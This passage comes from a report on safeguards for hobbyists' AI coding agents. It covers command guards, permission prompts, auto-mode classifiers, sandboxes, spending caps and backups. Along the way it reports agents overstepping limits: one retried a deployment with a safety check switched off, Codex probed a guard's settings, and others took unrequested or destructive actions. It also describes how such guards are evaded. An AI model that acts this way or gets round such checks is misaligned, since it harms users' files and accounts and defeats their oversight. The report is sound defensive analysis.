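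Destructive Command Guard began as a Python script by Jeffrey Emanuel, and Darin Gordon rewrote it in Rust, a faster language. The program shortens each command to a standard form, then checks it against 34 safe patterns and 16 destructive ones, and allows anything that matches neither. Optional packs add rules for areas such as databases and cloud services.

The guard still matches patterns, but it first separates the parts of a command that the shell will execute from those that are only data. It therefore lets an agent search a document for the words "git reset --hard", but blocks the agent from passing the same words to a second shell to run. A step like this is designed to prevent the false alarm in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's system. When the guard blocks a reset, it suggests `git stash`, which sets the unsaved edits aside so that the user can get them back.

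Even a good parser can check only the text of a command. An agent can write a script in one step and run it in the next, and the second command then contains little more than the script's name. Emanuel's documentation lists this as a limitation, along with file changes made directly from Python or JavaScript. kenryu likewise warns that cc-safety-net is not a sandbox.

### Replacing the command with a reversible one

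A guard can make a risky command safer instead of refusing it. omamori, a guard for macOS, puts wrappers in front of a few system commands. When an agent tries to delete a folder, the wrapper moves it to the Trash instead. Before running a hard reset for an agent, the wrapper stashes the unsaved edits. omamori blocks force-pushes and several other commands outright. The wrappers apply these rules only when they detect an AI tool, so the same commands behave normally when the user types them.

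Moving files to the Trash instead of blocking their deletion makes mistakes in the rules less disruptive. If a text-matching guard wrongly blocks a deletion, the agent has to stop or find another way. If omamori wrongly diverts one, the task continues and an unneeded folder stays in the Trash. An optional setting makes omamori also consider what the command would affect. It then lets a hard reset run and only logs it if there are no unsaved edits to lose, and it blocks the deletion of source code instead of moving it to the Trash.

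Only some actions have a reversible version. A wrapper can keep a copy of a file on the user's disk, but it can't recall an email. omamori also doesn't detect deletions an agent makes through a programming language such as Python. The developer left out this check after finding no real incidents of this kind in the tools omamori supports.

### Compiling rules from plain English

The designs described so far need somebody to write patterns. In *IronCurtain*, the security engineer Niels Provos describes an assistant whose user writes a "constitution" in ordinary sentences, which software turns into fixed rules. He describes IronCurtain as a research prototype.

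In Provos's example, the constitution permits all local Git operations within the sandbox and requires human approval for all other Git operations. IronCurtain compiles this into lists of named operations. The agent can view the history, add files, save a version and merge freely, but it needs the user's approval to push, pull, fetch or clone. A trusted process outside the agent applies the lists to each call. Each call names its operation and lists its inputs separately, so the process doesn't have to determine which words in a line of shell text will execute. When the process denies a call, it returns the relevant part of the constitution as the reason.

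A language model translates the original intent into rules but has no part in applying the finished rules. Provos told Help Net Security (*IronCurtain*, 2026) that a second component invents test cases to expose gaps and contradictions, a third compares the rules with the original intent, and a fourth keeps revising the rules.

None of these steps can correct a sentence that doesn't express what the user wanted. Read literally, "all local operations" includes a hard reset, which destroys unsaved work. The sample constitution on the IronCurtain site is stricter and requires approval before a reset, a rebase or a merge, although the first example allowed merging without approval. A user could easily write either version without noticing the difference.

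Zheng and colleagues built a system in which a model turns written rules into checks, and measured how often the translation goes wrong. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the system's 18 false alarms. The system detected 77.2% of violations at first, and 94.7% after the model had one chance to revise the rules that had missed something. So a compiled rule is worth testing on a few commands before anyone relies on it.

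### When the check itself breaks

A hook can crash, time out or receive a command it can't parse. A hook that lets the command through when this happens is fail-open, and one that blocks it is fail-closed.

Claude Code's hooks are mostly fail-open, meaning that if a hook fails, the command usually runs anyway. A program reports how it ended with a number, its exit code, and by convention 1 means failure. But according to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, only exit code 2 blocks the call, and other non-zero codes count as errors that don't block it. A home-made hook that exits with 1 to refuse a command therefore doesn't stop it. *Claude Code Hooks FAQ*, from yurukusa's hook collection, specifically warns against this mistake. Newer versions have a setting that makes a failing hook block the action, according to claude.nagdy.me, a guide to Claude Code.

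Destructive Command Guard deliberately fails open, allowing any command that takes it longer than a fifth of a second to examine, so that a fault in the guard never holds up the agent. This is hard to reconcile with another of its stated principles, that never letting a dangerous command through is worth some false alarms. CC Safety Net has handled configuration problems in more than one way. In July 2026, it blocked commands for users whose custom rules were in an outdated format until they converted the rules. By November, it fell back to its default rules when a settings file was broken, which keeps the agent working with some protection.

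Checkers also differ in how they handle a command that no rule covers. A denylist allows it, while Manual mode in Anthropic's Claude Code requires the user's approval. Requiring approval is safer when the agent tries something unexpected, but the user has to answer more prompts.

A fail-open fault doesn't stop work the way a fail-closed one does, so it can go unnoticed until the hook is needed. It therefore makes sense to test a fail-open hook regularly with a command it should block. Destructive Command Guard has a mode for this that evaluates a command without running it. *Harness Engineering* describes a similar test in Codex, where each rule in the policy file can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. Two such examples would have exposed both errors in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's pattern, if the owner had thought of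 them beforehand.

### Keeping the agent away from the settings

A hook and its settings are ordinary files that the agent can usually edit. An agent whose command keeps failing might mistake the hook for a faulty script and change it to let the command through. The hook can also be lost by accident. Emanuel's documentation warns that Claude Code may remove it when rewriting the settings file, and recommends a check that runs whenever a new terminal opens and warns the user if the hook is missing.

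omamori blocks agents from editing its files, uninstalling it or switching off its rules. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so later tampering shows. The developer published a case from 23 April 2026, when Codex was renewing its login to the note-taking service Notion. Codex tried to read its own settings file, and omamori blocked it. Codex then tried to use omamori's "explain" command to find out what the guard would permit, and omamori blocked that as well. In the end Codex used the normal login command and completed the task. This is one episode on one developer's machine, and nothing in the task was hostile. It suggests that an agent may probe a guard simply because the guard is in its way.

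Other small projects promise similar protection. According to the readme of Constitution (2026), an open-source rule framework, the agent can neither bypass nor modify its rules. That is a strong claim for software that runs on the same machine as the agent. The guarantees of research systems usually depend on keeping the rules and their enforcement out of the agent's control. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, assumes that the agent can't change the policy and that the monitor is protected from modification. In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but not remove any. A hobbyist can get some of this protection by keeping the hook and its settings under an administrator account that the agent can't use.

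### Reference monitors

Security researchers have studied this kind of check, which they call a reference monitor, since the 1970s. A reference monitor must check every request, resist tampering, and be simple enough to verify. A hobbyist's hook usually falls short on the first two. Dhuri's gate came closer, because every request to the service had to pass through it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A hobbyist's hook has the same three parts, with a tool call as the trigger and a text pattern as the condition.

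In tests, rules written in the AgentSpec language stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and added only milliseconds of delay. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The usual response to a risk was to ask a person, and the researchers played that role themselves. The result therefore shows that the language can express the right rules, but it is weaker evidence of protection against dangers nobody has described yet. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model, which saw a tenth of the cases as examples, caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest.

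Zheng and colleagues designed a harder test, using 38 rules from popular public projects rather than hobbyists' own. They had an agent produce 190 runs, 114 of which broke a rule. Text matching on tool calls, which many hooks use, led to a correct outcome in 38 of the 114 violations and wrongly interfered with 28 of the 76 compliant runs. ActPlane, which watches what programs do from inside the operating system, led to a correct outcome in 86 of the violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of the compliant runs.

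When the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call, text matching did about as well as ActPlane, but it missed nearly everything when the forbidden effect was inside a program with a harmless-looking name. The totals confirm that the limitation Emanuel lists is serious, but they don't show how often a hook would fail in everyday use, because two thirds of the violations were indirect by design.

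*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its effects, instead of predicting what the command will do. If the effects comply with the policy, the system makes them permanent. Otherwise, it discards them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. A hook that checks each command's text in isolation must allow both uploads or block both. Tether allows the first and blocks the second because it has tracked where the confidential data went.

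On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. That scope excludes databases and background services Tether couldn't trace, as well as attacks that break no rule about files or networks. *Kairos* (2026) takes a related approach, holding an action's effects until a monitor has validated them. Both are much more complex than a hook. Snapshots give hobbyists a rough equivalent by letting them undo an action's effects afterward.

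The upload example also shows why a check may need a record of earlier commands. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a fixed check can enforce only rules that depend on what it can record. A hook that keeps no record between calls can't enforce "run the tests before saving", because that rule depends on earlier commands. Zheng and colleagues found at least one rule of this kind in 81% of 64 popular projects. Only 26.4% of the rules about observable actions included everything a check would need. Applying the rest required knowledge of the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests.

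Blocking bad actions can help an agent complete more of its tasks, because some mistakes damage data that the rest of the task depends on. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found this using small Python tests, similar to a hobbyist's hook, on a benchmark whose tools would otherwise have let the bad actions through.

### "It is only there for accidents"

*One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the class of test. Not all of the denylists came from hobbyists.

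Hobbyists can reply that even a fragile denylist can catch honest mistakes. In the guard's documentation, Emanuel assumes an agent that is "well-intentioned but fallible" and concedes that a determined attacker can get past the guard. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't searching for a gap in the list, so it will probably use the most common form of a command, which the list covers. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard was fragile, but it blocked 17 risky commands in under four weeks.

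The reply is right about the purpose of these tools, but it assumes that accidents take a predictable form. In normal use, an agent can put an option before "reset", or write a script and run it, without intending to evade a check.

It also leaves out what happens after the first refusal, when the agent still has a task to finish and knows that one route is blocked. Anthropic's agent that retried a deployment with the check switched off was working on its user's task, and Codex was only trying to log in. The first command may be an accident, but the agent finds the second by searching for something that works. Ray argues formally that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, records of unguarded runs may not show how well a guard will perform. A refusal that names a safe alternative helps by directing the agent's search toward something harmless.

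Many accidents involve only commands that nobody would put on a denylist. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. An agent that moves 200 notes into the wrong folders uses the same command it would use to move them into the right ones. *Agenra* points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy.

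The reply fails once an agent reads text from strangers. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page is carrying out the instructions of someone who may have studied the guard, so the fragility figures apply in full. A denylist is therefore a reasonable defence for an agent that works only on its owner's files, provided those files are backed up. An assistant that reads email needs a stronger defence in addition to the denylist.

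Rules made for each task cover more than a general list of dangerous commands. Zheng and colleagues had a model read the descriptions of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks and write rules for each before the agent began. These rules prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without them. They were also triggered on 16% of the tasks that would have been safe anyway, often enough that users would soon want to turn them off.

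## Asking the human for approval, and why users stop reading the prompts

When a command checker can't decide whether to allow an action, it can ask the user, who knows what the task is for and which notes have no other copy. A permission prompt only helps if the user reads it, and the evidence so far suggests that users often don't, so asking whenever a rule is in doubt may be less safe than it seems.

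### What one click can grant

Suppose the agent tidying the notes folder wants to run a Python script. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness shows the command and waits. The user can approve it once, refuse it, or in many cases approve it and choose "don't ask again". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Manual mode and five alternatives:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
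| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, with edits blocked until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Whatever a second model, the classifier, doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance, with everything else refused |
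| Bypass | Almost everything |

Choosing "Don't ask again" saves an allow rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic, a rule saved this way covers only what the prompt named, but users can also write rules by hand, as broad as they like. A rule for `npm run build` permits one command, while a rule for any command that starts with `python` permits anything a Python program can do, such as deleting a folder or uploading a file of passwords. The harness still asks about other commands, so the user seems to be in control, but agents use Python for many kinds of routine file work, and that work no longer triggers a prompt.

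*Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of trying to stop these prompts, shows how people arrive at such rules. During a software release, Claude Code asked the developer for the fourteenth time whether it could read a log. The developer wrote more than 80 allow patterns, but the prompts kept coming. Meanwhile, one project's settings had collected 226 one-off approvals, some containing access tokens. The developer replaced them all with permission for any shell command, plus three rules against deleting the whole disk or home folder. The developer now concedes in the post that those three rules did not limit what the agent could do to a cloud account or a database. Two weeks after switching to a clean list of six lines, the developer found more than 130 entries in it, having "resumed approving commands without noticing how the file was changing".

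Bypass mode, which its fans call YOLO mode (for "you only live once"), removes nearly all the prompts. The user's deny rules still apply, and Claude Code still asks before some deletions, such as deleting the user's entire home folder. In a terminal, it refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the deletion check can miss some commands, and recommends bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can't damage the user's own system.

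### How often users approve

In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. The figures cover users in general, including professionals at large companies, rather than hobbyists specifically.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive reviewer would also approve. The comparison with plans shows that the same users will read and push back when asked about something they have an opinion on. It isn't conclusive evidence of carelessness either, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different approach.

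As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for language interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command. If these are shares of all active users, as their 48% total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

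Developers partly confirm this when asked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three in ten were more careful at work than on personal projects, so hobby use may get less scrutiny than these figures suggest. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

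### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Researchers can tell careless approval from reasonable approval only if they know which command was dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval caused no damage.

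The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and allowed 110.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts and so make up more of the late results. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

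The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at home. They had no personal files to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. The experiment also counted only misses, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Interpreting the 89% therefore requires a measure of false alarms as well. In March, Anthropic had reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees.

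Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Willison found the argument about fatigue convincing but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asked for independent confirmation of the article's prompt-injection tests.

Even so, the gap is too large for these doubts to explain easily. At three times the testers' rate, people working on their own files would still catch only about 41%.

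People can do considerably better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They saw only 18 prompts, each stating the amount or recipient in plain language, and had nothing else to do. The actions were also less alarming than those in Anthropic's experiment. For example, most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The two experiments' percentages therefore can't be compared directly, but Yan's result suggests that short sessions and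 clear wording help.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

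This is weaker evidence than the experiment, even though it comes from real work. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use. The comparison is skewed if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

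### What earlier research predicted

Security researchers knew about this problem long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites several earlier studies of it. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept a consent dialog more or less automatically when it looks like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users looked at or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Each harmless prompt gives users more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

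Research on automation describes a related problem. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves. After an agent has proposed 49 sensible commands, its user has some reason to trust it and will tend to trust the fiftieth too.

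Not all warnings fail, however. Akhawe and Felt showed in 2013 that the effect of browser warnings depends heavily on their design, and agents' prompts are often badly designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. Like a text-matching hook, the user has only the script's name to go on, so even an attentive user couldn't make an informed decision.

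More prompts can therefore mean less safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though without testing real people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose one harness asks about everything, so that its user catches 5% of dangerous commands, and another asks so rarely that its user still catches 17%. If the second harness asks about a fraction $q$ of the dangerous commands, its user catches at least as many overall when

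$$0.17\,q \ge 0.05,$$

which means $q$ must be at least 0.29. The selective harness could fail to ask about 70% of the dangerous commands and still match the one that asks about all of them. But 5% is a very low standard, so neither harness should rely on prompts alone.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. Anthropic first made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, then in interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The user's own rules still come first, except that the harness suspends broad ones, such as "allow any Python command", until the session leaves auto mode. Otherwise, the commands most capable of damage would never reach the classifier.

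The classifier receives the user's messages, the rules file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a claim that the user had already agreed could lead it to a bad decision. The harness also leaves the results of tool calls out of its own requests to the classifier, because they might contain an attacker's text. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as a hard reset, the harness checks for unsaved work and sends the result to the classifier.

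The classifier decides in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it answers. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't authorise a force-push.

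After the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If no one is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. The user can also require a prompt for particular commands, even in auto mode.

The classifier avoids the problem of user fatigue, but it can't reliably enforce limits that the user never stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved. Overall, Claude Code's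 checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside the intended scope, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. Claude Code's also blocked 19 of 52 legitimate actions. These error rates are far higher than in Anthropic's experiment because the commands didn't look dangerous and broke only a restriction that the checker had no access to.

Stating the restriction helped, while using a stronger model didn't reliably do so. Yang and colleagues added one statement of scope to each request and submitted the same actions again. For Claude Code, misses fell from 67% in a repeat of the original test to 8%, and wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents redid the tasks with the restriction in place, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a hobbyist's won't always be. But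 a sentence like "only touch notes in the Archive folder" takes very little effort to add.

Auto mode also blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation, such as pushing code. That protection can disappear when the harness shortens the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must always apply. Anthropic's engineers described auto mode in March as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

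### Dropping the prompts

Many hobbyists had formed their own view of approval prompts before Anthropic published its experiment. The developer Mario Zechner's coding agent, Pi, runs without routine approval prompts by default. According to AI Engineer (2026), which summarised his conference talk, he doesn't think repeatedly confirming shell commands is enough to keep an agent secure. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison argued both for always using bypass mode and for never using it, because he got enormous value from unrestricted agents but was deeply worried by the risks.

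Approval prompts that stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, and fewer as the day goes on, may be worse than no safeguard if they make users feel safe. That doesn't mean an agent can do without any check, because in the same experiment a substitute caught most of the dangerous commands that human reviewers missed. Bypass mode doesn't use that substitute, and Anthropic states that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

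It is unclear from accident reports how much riskier bypass mode is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. A similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, start in bypass mode. The two figures cover different users and products, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the 28% alone is not enough to show that people who skip prompts have more accidents.

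Some hobbyists replace the prompt with a limit on what the agent can reach. One commenter in the forum thread *dangerously skip permissions* runs Claude Code in bypass mode inside a container that holds only what the agent needs. Another wrote a plugin that accepts prompts automatically but lets the user choose which ones. The container is the stronger design because it limits the damage even if every command runs, while the plugin depends on the user choosing the right prompts to accept.

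Others watch the agent instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a task that is going wrong slowly, but it is little use against a single destructive command, or when the user is away from the computer, as Summer Yue was when OpenClaw began deleting her email.

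### Asking fewer and better questions

Approving a plan is the most familiar alternative. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the folder and writes a plan, which the user can edit before approving. For the notes folder, the plan might propose moving 140 notes into five folders and deleting 12 empty ones. That is far easier to judge than 152 separate commands, and the user would probably notice if it listed a folder they wanted to keep. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans.

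An agent's commands can depart from the plan the user approved, so another check should follow approval. The first option Claude Code offers after a plan is to continue in auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, that option switches to bypass mode instead. In a terminal session started this way, the harness also doesn't block edits during planning.

With batching, the agent edits freely and the user reviews all the changes together afterward, for instance through version control. This works only while the changes are easy to undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval inside a harness that, like Tether, can undo a command after observing its effects. It also tests a file system that holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. For longer tasks, a review at the end may come too late. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in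 which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end.

Emails, payments and public posts can't be held in a staging area, so they are the actions most worth a prompt. Anthropic describes how to keep auto mode for ordinary work but require a human decision before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request. A hobbyist could do the same for sending messages or deleting anything outside the backed-up folders. Many users already make a similar distinction. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

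Asking less often doesn't guarantee better answers, though. In another part of Yan's study, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for participants who had to approve everything, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result doesn't refute the case for selective prompts. It does suggest that people choose "ask" to put off a decision, then approve the action when prompted.

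A firm refusal is better than a prompt when the user would always say no. Participants chose "never" for only 16 rules, but those rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered without anyone having to read a prompt. Ten of the 16 concerned private information, which the assistant didn't need for any part of the task. A "never" rule for spending money, however, would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride that the user had asked for.

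## Separate machines, limited keys, backups and stop switches

Written rules, hooks and permission prompts are meant to separate good actions from bad ones, but each lets some bad ones through. Other safeguards work without making that distinction, by limiting what the agent can reach, how much it can spend and how long it can run, and by keeping copies of whatever it might ruin.

### Four kinds of boundary

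The cheapest way to keep an agent out of its owner's files is to give it a separate user account. The operating system already stops one user from reading another's private files, so the agent can open only what the owner shares with it.

A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, with the programs it needs and any folders the owner mounts (makes visible inside the container). It still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software can let a program escape the container. Rashidi lists one such flaw from 2024, since patched, that gave containers access to the host's files.

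A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so it shares less with the host. A dedicated computer shares no hardware with the owner's main one.

| Boundary | What it separates | What stays exposed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The owner's private files and settings | Shared folders, installed programs, the kernel, the network | Low, with no extra software |
| Container | All files except mounted folders | Mounted folders, any keys inside, the host's kernel, the network | Some setup, and repairs when a tool is missing |
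| Virtual machine | The kernel as well | Shared folders, any keys inside, the network | More memory and disk space, and a second system to update |
| Dedicated computer | The hardware as well | Accounts the agent is logged into, other devices on the home network | The price of a computer, and a second machine to maintain |

The table lists the options by how much each one shares with the owner's system, not by measured strength. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation methods against one another on the same benchmark.

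What the owner lets the agent access usually matters more than whether it runs in a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer. An agent in a virtual machine can still delete every document if the owner has shared the whole home folder with it. A dedicated computer that is logged into the owner's email gives the agent access to the whole mailbox. A plain container may be safer than either if it holds just a read-only copy of the notes folder and an empty folder for the results.

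*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports about 13 harnesses, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those 207, where the extent of the damage was known, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, which a boundary around the folder could have prevented. The other 58% involved damage inside the folder, which the boundary would not have prevented. The reports come from professionals as well as hobbyists. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these figures are not accident rates.

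In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, or left valuable files exposed inside it. Some harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. After enough offers, users turn the sandbox off.

Vyskočil and colleagues started with only a container in their system, Terok, assuming that would be enough. They soon added protections for the network, the code repository and the agent's keys.

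### Network access and keys

An agent in a container with open internet access can send out any file it can read. Terok therefore blocks all outgoing connections except those on an allowlist for the task, and shows the owner a desktop notification when the agent tries a new address. An agent that sorts notes may need only its model provider's address. A coding agent also needs sites for documentation and software packages, and some permitted sites accept uploads, so files could still leave through them.

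Allowlists are easy to get wrong. *Be the Heart, Respect the Bark* (2026), a guide to running OpenClaw on a Mac mini, gives the agent its own account and keys and leaves messaging, web browsing and scheduled tasks off at first. Its firewall rule blocks all traffic from that account to anything outside the machine. But the guide also recommends a model that runs in Anthropic's cloud, which the agent couldn't reach under that rule. An owner who followed both instructions would have to loosen the rule, and might delete it instead. The guide also partly undoes the separation by letting the agent's account run two system commands with administrator rights and no password, including the one that manages background services. A useful test of a new setup is to check that the agent can reach its model provider and can't reach a site that isn't on the list.

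An API key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, and anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere. An agent needs a key for its model provider, but if it can read the key, it can also leak it. To prevent leaks, Terok stores keys in a vault outside the container. The agent sends its request without the real key, and a proxy adds the key after the request leaves the container. The agent can't copy the key this way, but it can still misuse the service through the proxy. Terok also has the agent submit code changes to a private copy of the repository, and the owner decides which ones to pass on to the shared version.

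A hobbyist without a vault can still give each agent its own keys with as few rights as possible, such as a calendar key that can read appointments but not change them. If one key leaks, the owner can cancel it without disrupting everything else. While building an agent, the owner can use test credentials, which open a practice version of a service. Many payment companies offer test keys that work only with imaginary cards. Replit applies the same idea by separating development databases from live ones.

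*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) similarly advises developers to run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict network access and keep credentials out of reach. It reports that Anthropic largely agrees, describing auto mode's classifier as a best-effort convenience and operating-system isolation with network control as the real boundary.

### What one leaked key can cost

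An agent that books real taxis can't use a test key, so the remaining safeguard is a limit on what its key can spend. Suppose that someone with the key can spend at most $r$ dollars an hour, and the owner cancels it after $t$ hours. Without a cap, the largest possible loss is $rt$. If the service enforces a monthly cap of $C$ dollars, of which the owner has already used $s$, the largest loss within that month is

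$$\min(rt,\; C - s).$$

In a made-up example, a key for a model provider leaks at 6 pm on a Friday, and the owner cancels it 63 hours later, at 9 am on Monday. The provider's usage limits allow up to $40 of spending an hour. Before the leak, the owner had used $20 of the month's budget, none of it on that Friday.

| Arrangement | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| No cap | 63 × $40 = $2,520 |
| Email alert at $50, but no cap | $2,520 if nobody reads the email |
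| Monthly cap of $50 | $30 |
| Monthly cap of $50, with spending totals an hour late | $30 + $40 = $70 |
| Monthly cap of $50, with a new month starting on Sunday | $30 + $50 = $80 |
| Daily cap of $5 | 4 calendar days × $5 = $20 |

Without a cap, the loss grows by $960 a day, so it depends mostly on how quickly the owner notices. With a cap, the response time hardly matters. A cap also limits what an agent can spend if it gets stuck in a loop overnight. Prepaid credit works the same way, as long as automatic top-ups are off. However, a low cap can stop the agent partway through legitimate work.

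None of this helps with losses other than money. A thief with the key to an email account can copy years of messages within the first hour without spending anything.

### Getting files back

For a notes folder, the simplest precaution is to save a commit in Git before the agent starts. If the agent ruins some notes, the owner can restore them from that commit. Git can also create a worktree, a second working copy of the project, for the agent to edit. The owner then merges the changes that look right.

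Git has gaps, however, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out. It covers only files inside the repository and skips any the owner has told it to ignore, which are often large or contain passwords. It also keeps the history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete.

A snapshot records the state of a whole disk or folder at one moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to save an agent's working state. A Git worktree takes 0.1 to 1 second, copying a folder can take up to 10 seconds, and a disk snapshot on a file system such as Btrfs takes 0.1 seconds or less. All three restore files but not running programs. If the owner restores the notes while the agent is still running, the agent's conversation will describe files that have since changed, so starting a new session is safer.

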